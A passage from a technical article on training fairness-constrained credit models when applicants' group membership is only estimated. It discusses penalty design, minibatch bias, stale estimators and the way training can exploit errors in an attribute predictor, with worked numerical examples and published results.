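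However, training with the absolute penalty can overshoot a gap of zero. With step size × λ = 1, one step on the penalty alone gives scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 and a gap of +0.06. The next step returns the scores to their starting values. The step size has to shrink over time for the gap to settle near zero.

Both penalties also fall if the lender approves fewer people. Halving all four scores reduces the gap from −0.24 to −0.12 but leaves group 1's average at 61% of group 0's. Some legal tests use this ratio. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, cite the four-fifths rule in US employment law, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's.

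The fairret framework of Buyl and colleagues defines each group's violation as |γₖ/γ − 1|, where γₖ is the group's average score and γ is the overall average. In the example, the group averages are 0.38 and 0.62 and the overall average is 0.5, so the violation is 0.24 for both groups. Halving every score leaves it at 0.24 because the ratios stay the same. The framework combines the groups' violations into one penalty with a norm or a smooth version of the maximum.

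To cover other fairness criteria, Buyl and colleagues define the group statistic as

γₖ = E[Sₖ(α₀ + f β₀)] / E[Sₖ(α₁ + f β₁)]

The developer chooses the four functions α₀, β₀, α₁ and β₁, which can depend on features and outcomes. Demographic parity uses β₀ = α₁ = 1 and sets the others to zero. Equal opportunity uses β₀ = α₁ = Y, which drops everyone whose outcome is negative.

Sₖ can take values other than 0 and 1. Buyl and colleagues suggest using a probability from another classifier when the true group is unknown, and putting π and 1 − π into the formula gives exactly the two group rates in the weighted estimate. Their experiments used recorded attributes, some of them continuous, rather than predicted ones. For equal opportunity, the lender would also need a different predictor. The formula includes only people who repaid, so π has to be the probability that someone with features x who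 repaid belongs to group 1.

### Penalties based on the nearest fair scores

A second type of fairret penalises the distance between the model's scores and the nearest set of fair scores. At each step, the program finds the closest scores that satisfy the criterion and keep the overall average unchanged, then holds them fixed while it calculates the penalty. Buyl and colleagues found that ten rounds of optimisation were enough to produce usable fair scores.

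With squared distance, this adds little for two groups and demographic parity. In the four-type example, the nearest fair scores are 0.52, 0.48, 0.44 and 0.56, each differing from the original by 0.8wᵢ. The distance penalty is then a constant times Δ², provided that no fair score would have to leave the range 0 to 1. Other distances give different gradients. The main version in the paper uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between probabilities closely related to cross-entropy.

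Buyl and colleagues tested the penalties on neural networks, using four datasets with ten random splits each. For demographic parity and equal opportunity, both types of penalty reduced unfairness with little loss in the model's ability to rank people by outcome, and the Kullback–Leibler version did clearly better than the smooth maximum. The results were much worse for criteria whose denominator contains the model's scores, such as predictive parity, which requires equal repayment rates among approved applicants across groups. The smooth maximum never increased unfairness on these criteria, but the Kullback–Leibler version usually made both fairness and ranking worse.

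The penalty also determines which kind of unfairness training reduces. Using the Adult data with known groups, *MIFair* compares its mutual-information penalty with one that adds up each subgroup's deviation from the overall approval rate. At 90% of the maximum penalty strength, the two models had similar mutual information (0.0045 and 0.0054). The other method had a lower sum of deviations than MIFair (0.081 versus 0.191), but also lower accuracy (60.2% versus 78.8%).

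### Gradients for the other estimators

The threshold estimate is as easy to differentiate as the weighted one, because the assigned groups stay fixed as long as π is fixed. In the four-type example, its weights are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. However, training on the threshold estimate closes the wrong gap. The smallest change that brings it to zero gives scores of 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, but the weighted estimate is still −0.04.

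**Adjusted counts.** To use scores with this method, the lender counts each applicant as f(x) of an approved person and 1 − f(x) of a refused one. The rest of the calculation is smooth as long as tpr and fpr are constants. Dividing by tpr − fpr magnifies both the slope of the estimated share and errors in the count, by a factor of 1.67 when tpr is 0.8 and fpr is 0.2.

The tpr and fpr also depend on the model if the lender fits separate quantifiers for accepted and refused people, as Fabris and colleagues recommend. Suppose the model accepts 20 auxiliary members of group 1, and the attribute predictor labels 16 of them correctly, so tpr is 0.8. If the model then accepts one more member, whom the predictor mislabels, tpr falls to 16/21, or 0.76. With an fpr of 0.2 and a raw count of 40%, the estimated share rises from 33.3% to 35.6%, a change that a gradient leaves out if it treats tpr as a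 constant.

The lender can remove the jumps by also weighting the auxiliary people by their scores. The true positive rate among the approved becomes Σ kᵢ f(xᵢ) / Σ f(xᵢ), summed over auxiliary members of group 1, and the gradient can include it. When the raw count is below fpr, the formula gives a negative share. If the program replaces that share with zero, the slope is also zero, and training gets no information about how to change the scores.

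**SLD.** Each round of SLD takes a share p and returns a new one, G(p), and the final estimate is the value for which G(p) = p. A program can calculate the gradient by differentiating through every round, or by applying calculus to the final equation. In the earlier example with one yes/no feature, write c for the fraction of approved applicants who have the feature. The slope of the final estimate is

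dp/dc = (∂G/∂c) / (1 − ∂G/∂p) = 0.441 / (1 − 0.735) = 1.67

The adjusted count has the same slope. A program that differentiates only the last round and treats the incoming share as a constant gets 0.44, about a quarter of the correct value. If the features carry little information about group membership, ∂G/∂p is close to 1. SLD then needs many rounds, and small errors in the data have large effects on the gradient.

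HDy selects the best-fitting share from a list, such as 0%, 1%, 2%. Small changes in the scores usually leave the selection unchanged, so the slope is zero until the estimate jumps to another value on the list. To get a gradient, the lender could search over all values between 0 and 1 and differentiate the condition that the distance is at its minimum. In the one-feature example, this again gives a slope of 1.67.

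These gradients for adjusted counts, SLD and HDy come from the formulas rather than experiments. Wang and colleagues sort methods for incomplete group data into six families, none of which is quantification.

### Equal average scores with unequal decisions

Suppose four applicants from group 1 have scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and four from group 0 have scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. Both groups average 0.525, so any penalty on the difference in average scores is zero. With a cut-off of 0.5, the lender approves one applicant from group 1 and three from group 0, a gap in approval rates of −0.50.

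The same thing can happen in the four-type example if everyone of a type has the same score. The gradient step cuts the gap in scores by 60%, but the lender still approves types 3 and 4, so the weighted estimate of the gap in decisions stays at −0.50. At the nearest fair scores, where the gap in scores is zero, the lender approves types 1 and 4, and the gap in decisions is +0.10.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, call the difference between the two gaps the surrogate-fairness gap. A surrogate is a smooth function that stands in for the yes/no decision. The problem is worst when the surrogate is the model's raw output, which has no upper or lower limit until a sigmoid function converts it into a score between 0 and 1. A few people with extreme raw outputs can then balance the averages without affecting anyone else's decision.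 Yao and colleagues found that these people made up 7.6% of the Adult test data, 5.1% of COMPAS and 0.8% of Bank Marketing, a dataset about selling deposit accounts. The models predicted a positive outcome for almost all of them.

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) identified another flaw in penalties on raw outputs in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*. Adding a constant to everyone's raw output changes who is above the cut-off, but it does not change the penalty, because the weights add up to zero. A model with a penalty of zero can therefore become more or less fair in its decisions while the penalty stays at zero. Penalising the scores avoids this flaw, since the sigmoid turns an equal shift in raw outputs into unequal shifts in scores.

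Lohaus and colleagues also found that flexible models make the problem worse. They trained models on 1,000 people from the Adult dataset with a limit on the difference in average raw outputs. The limit worked for simpler models, but tightening it had no effect on the gap in decisions when the models were flexible. They explain that a flexible model can satisfy the limit by changing its outputs for a few selected people.

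### Closer approximations to the decision

The most direct remedy is to make the surrogate steeper, so that it is closer to a yes/no decision. Yao and colleagues multiply the raw output by a number w before applying the sigmoid. In the eight-applicant example, w = 10 gives average values of 0.26 for group 1 and 0.74 for group 0, so the penalty uses a gap of −0.47, close to the true −0.50.

A steeper surrogate gives almost no gradient for people far from the cut-off. With w = 10, the slope for the applicant with a score of 0.9 is practically zero, while the slope at the cut-off is ten times the usual. If w is too large, few people affect the gradient and training becomes difficult. Yao and colleagues chose w from 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 according to fairness on validation data.

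They compared surrogates on linear classifiers with known groups. The table gives test accuracy followed by the absolute gap in decisions.

| Surrogate in the penalty | Adult | Bank Marketing | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.838 / 0.182 | 0.910 / 0.192 | 0.666 / 0.281 |
| Raw output | 0.810 / 0.060 | 0.892 / 0.037 | 0.636 / 0.039 |
| Ordinary score (w = 1) | 0.802 / 0.033 | 0.889 / 0.021 | 0.629 / 0.034 |
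| Steeper score | 0.805 / 0.029 | 0.889 / 0.014 | 0.627 / 0.030 |

On Adult, replacing raw outputs with ordinary scores removed almost half of the remaining gap, and the steeper curve added little. The differences on the other two datasets were small compared with the variation between runs. On Bank Marketing, for example, the standard deviation of the gap was between 0.03 and 0.045 for every penalty. These results come from linear classifiers, for which Lohaus and colleagues found the problem mildest, so the benefit may be larger for flexible models.

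Yao and colleagues also tried rescaling the surrogate for one group during training, to keep the gap in surrogates equal to the gap in decisions. This reduced the gap on Adult from 0.060 to 0.053 with raw outputs, but increased it from 0.029 to 0.037 with the steeper score.

Other researchers have proposed different curves. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) uses a hyperbolic tangent, which, on a small artificial dataset, follows the true gap more closely than raw outputs do. *SLIDE* (Kim, Ohn and colleagues, 2022) uses a surrogate designed so that, as the sample grows, a model that meets the surrogate limit also meets the true limit.

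Khatti and colleagues use a smoothed step function, which usually gave them better results than a sigmoid. Steeper versions of both worked better and did not make training harder with their algorithm, which imposes a strict limit on unfairness instead of a penalty. According to their theorem, if every surrogate value is within γ of 0 or 1 and the gap in surrogates is at most ε, then the gap in decisions is at most ε + γ.

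This bound is slightly too small. In the eight-applicant example, γ is 0.4 and the gap in scores is zero, but the gap in decisions is 0.5. Allowing for the largest possible errors in each group gives a bound of (ε + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 0.67 here. The correction hardly matters for a steep surrogate. With γ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.063 instead of 0.060.

### Searching for a fair model

Lohaus and colleagues took a different approach in SearchFair, which uses an inaccurate surrogate but checks the actual decisions. Its penalty uses the signed gap, so increasing λ moves the model from favouring one group to favouring the other. They prove that, under certain conditions, the gap in decisions changes continuously with λ, so it must be zero for some λ. SearchFair finds this value by repeatedly halving the range of λ values.

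On six datasets, SearchFair always brought the gap close to zero, and only one of the other trained methods matched it. This sometimes reduced accuracy. On Adult, every method that achieved demographic parity gave almost everyone the same decision. The proof also requires a strongly convex training problem, which has a single best solution, so it doesn't cover ordinary neural networks. A lender without S would have to check decisions using an estimate such as Δ_W, and the search would then find the λ at which the estimated gap is zero.

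Song and colleagues study when a smooth loss leads to the best decisions. They find that the result depends on how the accuracy and fairness surrogates interact, as well as on how good each one is. They give a condition, which developers can check before training, on the slopes of both surrogates at the cut-off. When it holds, minimizing the smooth loss also minimizes the combined error and unfairness of the actual decisions. Their results cover versions of the logistic, hinge and exponential losses, for both demographic parity and equal opportunity. However, the fairness term in their theory is an average over individuals, so the results do not directly cover a penalty on the squared gap.

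## Re-estimating the gap at each training step

Once the estimated gap has a gradient, the lender can use it in a training loop. Before training, the lender fits the attribute predictor on the auxiliary set, calculates π for every applicant in the main data and stores the values. Training then repeats six steps.

1. Draw a random batch of applicants, with their features, outcomes and stored values of π.
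2. Score the batch with the current model.
3. Estimate the group gap from the scores and π, or with a quantifier.
4. Form the mixed loss, which is the batch's average prediction loss plus λ times the squared estimate.
5. Update the model with a gradient step on the mixed loss.
6. Decide whether to refit the estimator to the updated model, then return to step 1.

Training without a penalty omits steps 3 and 6. In step 3, a small batch contains few members of the smaller group, so the estimated gap is noisy. In step 6, an estimator fitted to the model's earlier decisions may no longer describe its current ones.

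### Why small batches exaggerate the gap

The average prediction loss in a random batch is unbiased: it is too high in some batches and too low in others, and over many steps the errors cancel. The squared gap does not behave this way, even if the estimated gap Δ̂ is itself unbiased. Squaring makes errors in both directions positive, so they add up:

E[Δ̂²] = Δ² + Var(Δ̂)

Suppose the lender knows everyone's group, group 1 makes up 10% of applicants, and a fair model approves half of each group. A batch of 64 contains on average 6.4 members of group 1 and 57.6 of group 0. The variance of an approval rate among n people is 0.5 × 0.5 / n, so the variance of the gap is about 0.25/6.4 + 0.25/57.6 = 0.043. The true gap is zero, but the squared gap measured on each batch averages 0.043, equivalent to a constant gap of 0.21. In batches of 1,024 the average is 0.0027, equivalent to a gap of 0.05.

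This excess depends on the model, so it affects the gradient. When the penalty uses scores instead of decisions, the variance of the gap is v₁/n₁ + v₀/n₀, where v₁ and v₀ are the variances of the scores within each group and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people from each group in the batch. Training can reduce this variance by pulling the scores within a group toward their average, which makes the model worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones. In the batch of 64, v₁ counts nine times as much as v₀, so this effect is mainly on the smaller group. With λ = 10 and a standard deviation of 0.3 in both groups, noise adds about 0.16 to the loss of a model whose average scores are already equal across the two groups.

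The problem also affects penalties that compare the whole distribution of scores in each group. *Metrizing Fairness* (Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn, 2022) proves that such a penalty, when computed on a batch, is on average at least as high as the true penalty. For a fair model it is strictly higher, unless everyone has the same score. Mutual information estimated by counting is also too high on average in small samples, so *MIFair* should have the same problem in its minibatches.

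The amount of noise also depends on the estimator. In the four-type example, π has a variance of 0.075, while true group labels would have a variance of 0.25. If scores are unrelated to π, the weighted estimate has 30% of the variance the lender would get with known groups. Adjusted counts are noisier because dividing by tpr − fpr = 0.6 multiplies the variance of each estimated share by 2.8.

### How large a batch has to be

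The simplest remedy is a larger batch. Buyl and colleagues tested this in 2023 with an unfair model that predicts income from US census data. They divided 39,133 test cases into batches of different sizes and compared the average penalty across batches with the penalty for the whole set. Small batches overestimated the penalty, but the average was close to the whole-set value once batches reached about 1,024 cases. The smallest batches were nearly useless because some contained no members of one group. To be safe, the researchers trained all their models with batches of 4,096.

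The test measured the penalty of a single finished model that was clearly unfair, so the excess was small relative to the penalty. As training closes the gap, the same excess makes up a larger share of the penalty. In the example with a 10% minority, the batch would need about 7,000 people to bring the excess down to the square of a 0.02 gap.

Large batches also have drawbacks. Large models may not leave enough memory for them, and the lender gets fewer updates from each pass through the data. Rychener and colleagues compared their method with another group's, which uses the whole dataset at every step. On a dataset about drug use, the two reached almost the same trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but training took 7 seconds with batches and 416 seconds without.

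### Removing the noise from the square

Another option is to split the batch into two random halves, estimate the gap separately in each, and use the product Δ̂ₐΔ̂ᵦ in place of the square. Noise in one half is independent of noise in the other, so the average of the product is exactly Δ². The gradient, Δ̂ₐ∇Δ̂ᵦ + Δ̂ᵦ∇Δ̂ₐ, is also unbiased. For a fair model, one batch might give estimates of +0.2 and −0.3, with a product of −0.06, while another might give a positive product, but the products average zero over many batches.

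Splitting the batch uses only one of many possible divisions. Rychener and colleagues use every pair of different people instead. Applied to the gap in average scores, their estimator replaces the square of a group's average with the average product f(xᵢ)f(xⱼ) over all pairs i ≠ j in that group. Algebraically, this subtracts the estimated noise from the squared gap:

Δ̂² − s₁²/n₁ − s₀²/n₀

Here s₁² and s₀² are the sample variances of the scores. For the eight applicants in the previous section, whose two groups both average 0.525, the result is 0 − 0.0625/4 − 0.0225/4 = −0.021. The estimate can be negative even though the squared gap cannot, and replacing negative values with zero would bring the bias back. In the example with batches of 64, the estimate over all pairs has a standard deviation of about 0.06, compared with about 0.09 for the product of two halves.

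The formula requires at least two members of each group, so Rychener and colleagues keep adding people to a batch until it has two from each. This distorts the prediction loss, because when a batch is extended to get a second member of group 1, the last person added is always from group 1. They reweight the losses to compensate. With a fixed dataset, it is simpler to draw a set number of people from each group.

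A lender without S can do neither, and does not need to. Let p be the average of π over all applicants and uᵢ = (πᵢ − p) / (p(1 − p)). The weighted estimate of the gap over all applicants is then the average of uᵢf(xᵢ). Averaging uᵢuⱼf(xᵢ)f(xⱼ) over pairs of different people in a batch gives an unbiased estimate of its square. This can be computed from any batch of two or more people, whoever they are. Subtracting a fixed number close to the average score from every f(xᵢ) reduces the noise in the batch estimates without changing the full-data gap. In the example with known groups and batches of 64, it halves the variance of the estimated gap.

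Rychener and colleagues trained small neural networks with and without the correction, penalizing the difference between whole score distributions. On artificial data with a numerical outcome, uncorrected training with batches of 4 stopped improving after about 500 people, when the loss was still high. With batches of 50, it improved slowly but was still improving after 4,000 people. Corrected training did best with batches of 4 because it could update the model more often without adding bias.

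They repeated the comparison on the drug-use data, with 1,413 people for training and 472 for testing. They measured unfairness as the largest difference between the groups in the share of people below any given score. Without a penalty, accuracy was at least 80% and unfairness was about 20%. The uncorrected penalty reduced unfairness, but the result depended heavily on the batch size. With the correction, batch size barely affected accuracy or unfairness. These networks had a single hidden layer of 16 or 20 units, so the tests don't show how much the correction matters for large models.

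### Running averages

The lender can also carry information from one batch to the next. After each batch it updates a running average of the gap,

m ← 0.9m + 0.1Δ̂

and uses 2λm∇Δ̂ as the slope of the penalty. The average determines how strongly the penalty pushes and in which direction, while the current batch determines how each parameter affects the gap. If the model changes slowly, the variance of m is a nineteenth of the variance of a single batch estimate. In the example with batches of 64, that is 0.0023, slightly better than a single batch of 1,024.

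However, if m includes the current batch, a tenth of the original bias remains in the gradient. Using the value of m from before the current batch removes this bias. The average also lags behind the model by about nine steps. If the gap has just changed from −0.05 to +0.05, m may still be negative, and the penalty will keep pushing the model in the old direction. Smaller model updates reduce the effect of this lag.

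The running average also follows from an exact rewriting of the penalty. For any gap,

Δ² = max over w of (2wΔ − w²)

and the maximum is at w = Δ. The expression in brackets contains Δ but not its square, so a noisy batch estimate does not bias it for a given w. The lender can update the model to reduce the penalty and update w to increase it. A gradient step on w with step size 0.05 gives 0.9w + 0.1Δ̂, exactly the running average above.

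*A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues, 2021) proposes FERMI, a method that applies the same idea to any number of groups and outcomes. With two groups and yes/no decisions, its unfairness measure equals Δ²p(1 − p) / (A(1 − A)), where A is the overall approval rate. Lowy and colleagues write this measure as a maximum over a matrix W, so that each batch provides unbiased gradients for both the model and W.

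They prove that training converges with any batch size, even one person at a time, to a point where the gradient of the mixed loss is close to zero. For a neural network, the model at that point may not be the best one. The bound on training time is loose. Halving the allowed gradient size can require up to 32 times as many gradient calculations, and a larger λ needs more steps. The group label sᵢ enters the formula linearly, so a lender could replace it with πᵢ and the gradients would still be unbiased for the penalty based on π.

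Lowy and colleagues tested FERMI on the Adult data with logistic regression and batch sizes from 1 to 64. With batches of 4, its accuracy-fairness trade-off was close to the one it reached using the whole dataset at each step. At a batch size of 1, none of the three other methods beat a baseline that replaces a random subset of the model's decisions with the most common one.

They also hid the sex of a random 90% of the people and calculated the fairness penalty from the remaining 3,000 or so. FERMI's trade-off became only slightly worse, while the other methods barely beat the baseline. In the more recent *FairSplit* experiments, most of the benefit was gone when 70% of the labels were missing. The two tests used different data, models and fairness methods, so it is hard to say which of these explains the different results. One likely factor is that logistic regression has few parameters,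 so a few thousand labelled people may be enough to constrain it. The labels in FERMI's test were also missing completely at random, which is rarely true of a voluntary survey.

Baharlouei and Razaviyayn (2023), who also co-wrote FERMI, returned to the question of batch size in *Dr. FERMI*. They state that a full-data algorithm run on batches fails to converge and may produce unfair models. It would be more exact to say that it optimises a different loss, one that includes the variance term. In their tests with batches of 2 and 8, FERMI and their new method kept their performance, while the other methods lost some of theirs. At a batch size of 8, FERMI took 641 seconds and used less than 800 MB of memory. Using the whole dataset took about as long but used more than 4 GB.

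They mainly address the possibility that the population may change after training, a problem that better batch estimates cannot solve. They trained models on Californian census data until the equal opportunity gap was 0.02, then tested them on data from all 50 states. FERMI's average gap was 0.051. Dr. FERMI, which penalises the worst case within a range around the training data, had an average gap of 0.035. Its accuracy was 69.7%, half a percentage point lower than FERMI's.

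*FairGrad* (Maheshwari and Perrot, 2022) avoids squaring the gap. After each model update, it adds 0.01 times each group's current advantage or disadvantage to that group's multiplier. The multipliers determine the weight of each group's errors in the loss. Some weights have to be negative, and Maheshwari and Perrot prove that a fair model sometimes cannot be reached without them.

Because the method adds up signed gaps, positive and negative noise cancels. A steady gap of 0.1 over 100 steps changes a multiplier by 0.1, whereas batch noise with a standard deviation of 0.21 adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 over the same steps. The method updates the multipliers using the model's actual decisions, even though it trains the model itself on a smooth loss. It therefore still corrects a model that gives groups equal average scores but unequal decisions. FairGrad needs to know everyone's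 group during training. It also warns that with only a few people per group, the estimates become unreliable and the model may be fair on the training data but not on new cases.

Averaging and larger batches reduce random errors only. If π itself is systematically wrong, every batch has the same error.

### When an estimator goes stale

The lender does not have to refit π for the weighted estimate if π uses all of the features that the lender's model uses, because changing the model does not change the probability that a person with given features belongs to group 1. Only the scores change, and step 2 recalculates them. The lender does not have to refit the separate predictor for equal opportunity either, because training the model does not alter who repaid in the past.

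An estimator can become outdated during training if it depends on whom the model approves, as the separate quantifiers for accepted and rejected people do. In the four-type example, the predictor's tpr is initially 0.55 and its fpr 0.15 among approved applicants, and 0.87 and 0.42 among refused applicants. With these rates, the adjusted count gives the correct gap of −0.24. If the earlier gradient step then changes the approval rates of the four types from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.39, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.66, the true gap becomes −0.10. The predictor now labels 42% of approved applicants and 58% of refused ones as group 1. Adjusting these shares with the old error rates gives 67% and 35%, and an estimated gap of +0.32.

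The lender would conclude that its model now strongly favours group 1 and would start to lower that group's scores. Smaller steps only delay the problem, because the stale estimate moves about 3.9 times as far as the true gap along this path and so reaches zero when the true gap is still −0.18.

Refitting after every step would correct the estimate but not its gradient. If the program treats tpr and fpr as constants when it calculates the slope of the gap, the result is still 3.9 times the true slope, and the penalty acts as if λ were much larger than the lender intended. To get the slope right, the program has to account for how the estimator changes with the model.

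### Training with an inner problem

Bilevel (nested) optimisation handles losses of this kind. The outer problem trains the model, and its loss contains the solution to an inner problem, which changes whenever the model does. For a lender, the inner problem would be fitting the quantifier to the current decisions.

In work from July 2026, Petrulionyte and colleagues apply this approach to models that predict a number and to sensitive attributes that can take many values, such as age or the ethnic make-up of a town. Few people share exactly the same value of such an attribute, so the program cannot simply average predictions within each group. The inner problem is therefore a regression that fits a function h(a) to predict the model's output f(x) from the attribute a, by minimising the average of (f(x) − h(a))². The best possible h(a) is the average prediction for people with attribute a.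 The outer loss is the squared prediction error plus α times the variance of h(a) across people. This variance is zero if the average prediction is the same for every value of the attribute.

They divide the training data into two samples, one to fit the regression h and the other to measure the prediction error. In each round, the program starts from the previous h, improves it with several steps on the first sample, and then updates the model once. They compare two ways of calculating the gradient for that update.

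The first uses a closed formula. With n people in the first sample and μ as the average of h, the slope of the penalty with respect to person i's prediction is

2α(h(aᵢ) − μ) / n

The penalty lowers person i's prediction if people with an attribute similar to theirs receive above-average predictions. The formula already accounts for how the best h changes with the model, so the program can treat the fitted h as a constant. With two groups, h consists of two averages, and the formula reduces to the gradient of the familiar λΔ² with λ = αp(1 − p), so a lender that knows the groups would gain nothing from the more complex method.

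The second method takes a few more regression steps and differentiates through them. It requires more time and memory, and the result is exact only if there are enough steps for h to respond fully. Suppose each step closes a tenth of the distance between h and the best fit. After five steps, h has made 41% of its full response, so the computed slope is only 41% of the correct one. The SLD example in the previous section had the same problem when a program differentiated only the last round.

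### Results of nested training

Petrulionyte and colleagues first tested both methods on artificial data for which they could calculate the best possible trade-off. The average of one input varied with the sensitive attribute, but only the spread of the other did. A model that satisfies their criterion can still use the second input. The closed formula followed the best trade-off over almost the whole range. Differentiating through the steps moved in the same direction but covered less of the range in the same number of updates, as expected when the slope is too small.

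They then used 21 public datasets and treated some of the numerical features as sensitive. For each of three limits on unfairness, they recorded which method had the lowest prediction error. Differentiating through the steps won most often under all three. The closed formula came second under the strictest and loosest limits, and an older method based on smoothing narrowly beat it under the middle one. The nested methods learned to predict from only half of the training outcomes, because the other half of the data went to the regression. Their competitors used all of the training outcomes.

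The third test used data on crime in 1,994 US communities, with ten percentages for race, age, foreign birth and command of English as the sensitive attribute. Both nested methods were among the best over most of the range, but so was a much simpler penalty on linear association between predictions and the attribute. The penalty took a median of 0.6 seconds to train, compared with 9 seconds for the closed formula, 47 for differentiating through the steps and 111 for the smoothing method. Under the heaviest fairness weight tested, differentiating through the steps did worse than smoothing in all five runs. The case for nested training is therefore strongest when the inner problem is clearly nonlinear, as it is for a quantifier that divides by tpr − fpr.

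### If the attribute is only predicted

In all of these experiments the researchers knew the sensitive attribute during training. A lender with an auxiliary set can still use the closed formula without an attribute predictor. The fairness part requires only features and S, so the lender can compute it on the auxiliary set, with μ as the average prediction there. The prediction part requires only features and outcomes, which the main data provide. At every step, the lender runs its current model on the people in the auxiliary set and penalises the gap it finds. If those people differ from the lender's applicants, the penalty will close the gap in the auxiliary set but may leave one among applicants.

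With only predicted probabilities, the lender might simply use π in place of the attribute in the regression. Petrulionyte and colleagues suggest something similar for job advertising, where one public dataset contains a yes/no guess of each user's gender, inferred from behaviour. They propose using the richer behavioural signal directly, but did not test this.

As a side effect, the change requires average predictions to be equal for every value of π, not just between the two groups. In the four-type example, scores of 0.52, 0.48, 0.44 and 0.56 reduce the weighted gap to zero. But they still differ across the values of π, so the nested penalty would keep pushing the scores together until they were all equal and the model could no longer distinguish the types. The weighted estimate avoids this because it compares only the two groups' averages.

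### Refitting every k steps

Petrulionyte and colleagues refit the regression before every update of the model, so their experiments don't test longer intervals. If refitting takes as long as c training steps and the lender does it every k steps, total training time is multiplied by 1 + c/k. With c = 200, refitting at every step would make training take 201 times as long, refitting every 100 steps would triple the time, and refitting every 1,000 steps would add 20%.

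The acceptable interval between refits depends on how fast the estimate's error grows. In the four-type example, the error grows by 2.9 times the movement of the true gap. To keep it below 0.01, the lender would have to refit whenever the gap had moved by about 0.0035. Closing the whole gap of 0.24 would take around 70 refits, far fewer than the thousands of steps in a typical training run. The lender cannot observe the true gap, but it can compare the estimates just before and just after each refit. If they differ by more than the tolerance, here 0.01, k is too large.

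A fixed k is wasteful because models change most at the beginning of training. The lender can refit often at first and less often later, or leave out the penalty until the model has settled. Buyl and colleagues left out the penalty by setting λ to zero for the first 20 of 100 passes through the data, though their reason was to let the model learn something before the penalty constrained it.

Refitting can also take much less computation if the attribute predictor stays fixed and only the correction changes, as Jaenich and colleagues did for search rankings. To update tpr and fpr, the lender scores the auxiliary people with the current model and recalculates a few averages. For an auxiliary set of 1,000, this takes about as much work as scoring one extra large batch, so the lender can do it at every step. Weighting these people by their scores, as described earlier, also corrects the gradient.

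Noise remains a problem because a batch of 64 with a 50% approval rate contains only 32 approved applicants, too few for SLD or an adjusted count to estimate a group's share reliably. The lender can run the quantifier on several thousand applicants every k steps, store the resulting gap as m, and use small batches only for ∇Δ̂, the effect of each parameter on the gap. The stored value is less noisy than a batch estimate, but it can be up to k steps old. A larger k therefore reduces computation but delays the penalty's response to changes in the gap.

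## How training exploits errors in the attribute predictor

An attribute predictor π that is wrong about particular kinds of people may still give the right gap in an audit of a finished model, if its errors happen to cancel out. Training can stop the errors from cancelling out, because it changes some people's scores more than others'.

Suppose the two groups are equally large and π is correct for everyone except two sets, each containing a tenth of all applicants. In the first set π is 0.9, but only half belong to group 1. In the second set π is 0.5, but 90% belong to group 1. If a model gives both sets the same average score, the errors cancel and the weighted estimate of the gap is exact. Now suppose group 1 is at a disadvantage, so the penalty raises the scores of people whose π is above 0.5. This includes the first set but not the second. If the first set's scores rise by 0.5, the estimated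 gap changes by 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5)/0.25 = 0.08. The true gap does not change, because the first set is split equally between the two groups.

If a gradient step on the penalty could change every score freely, the true gap would change by a fixed fraction of the estimated change, equal to the slope from a regression of S on π. If a predictor gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 when the true shares are 0.7 and 0.3, the slope is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so only half of the apparent improvement is real.

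### Two neighbourhoods with a hidden gap

Training can also go wrong when every value of π is correct. For example, neighbourhoods A and B might each have 100 applicants, with group 1 making up 80% of A and 20% of B. The attribute predictor uses only the neighbourhood, so π is 0.8 for everyone in A and 0.2 for everyone in B.

Early in training, the lender's model also relies on the neighbourhood alone. It approves 30 people in A and 70 in B, with no preference for either group within a neighbourhood. On average it approves 38% of group 1 and 62% of group 0, and the weighted estimate of the gap is correct, at −0.24.

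As training continues, the penalty pushes the model towards approving 50 people in each neighbourhood. The model also learns to use a second feature that predicts repayment and tends to be higher in group 0, such as length of credit history. In the extreme case, every member of group 0 ranks above their neighbours from group 1.

| Approved | Neighbourhood A | Neighbourhood B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
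| Group 1 | 30 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 30 of 100 |
| Group 0 | 20 of 20 | 50 of 80 | 70 of 100 |

The weighted estimate of the rate is (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 50)/100 = 50% for group 1 and also 50% for group 0, so the estimated gap is zero. The true gap is −0.40, larger than the early model's.

The penalty cannot prevent this because it gives everyone in a neighbourhood the same weight. Moving an approval from a member of group 1 to a neighbour from group 0 leaves the penalty unchanged, so only the prediction loss determines who gets it. If the lender knew S, the penalty would rise with each such move. Real features rarely separate groups this cleanly, so the hidden gap will usually be smaller.

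### When the weighted estimate is safe

Suppose π has the same average as S, namely p. The error in the weighted estimate for a model f is then

Δ_W − Δ = E[(π − S) f] / (p(1 − p))

In the example, the values of π for the 100 approved applicants add up to 50, but only 30 of them belong to group 1. The average of (π − S) f over all 200 applicants is therefore 20/200 = 0.10, and dividing by 0.25 gives the error of 0.40.

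An audit requires this average to be zero for one model. Training requires

E[(π − S) f] = 0 for every f that training can reach,

since otherwise the prediction loss or the penalty may lead to a model for which the estimate is wrong.

The condition holds if π is calibrated on all the features that f uses, meaning that among people with the same values of those features, the average π equals group 1's share. The model gives these people the same score, so the errors in π cancel within each such set. In the example, π is calibrated on the neighbourhood but not on the neighbourhood and credit history together. The usual calibration check would miss the problem because it only compares π with the true share among people who have the same π, and those shares are exactly 0.8 and 0.2.

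For equal opportunity, the average of (π − S) Y f must be zero, and the features on which π is calibrated must include the true outcome. Suppose that half of the people with certain features belong to group 1, and that 40% of group 1 repay, compared with 80% of the others. A predictor that ignores outcomes gives π = 0.5, but group 1 makes up only a third of those who repay (0.20/0.60).

A lender with an auxiliary set can test the condition for its current model by scoring the people in the set and averaging (π − S) f. If the average is not zero, the lender can refit π with the model's score as an extra input, which brings the average to zero for that model. It has to repeat this as the model changes. If it cannot meet the condition, it can use constraints that allow for a stated amount of error in π.

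### Parity for the predicted group

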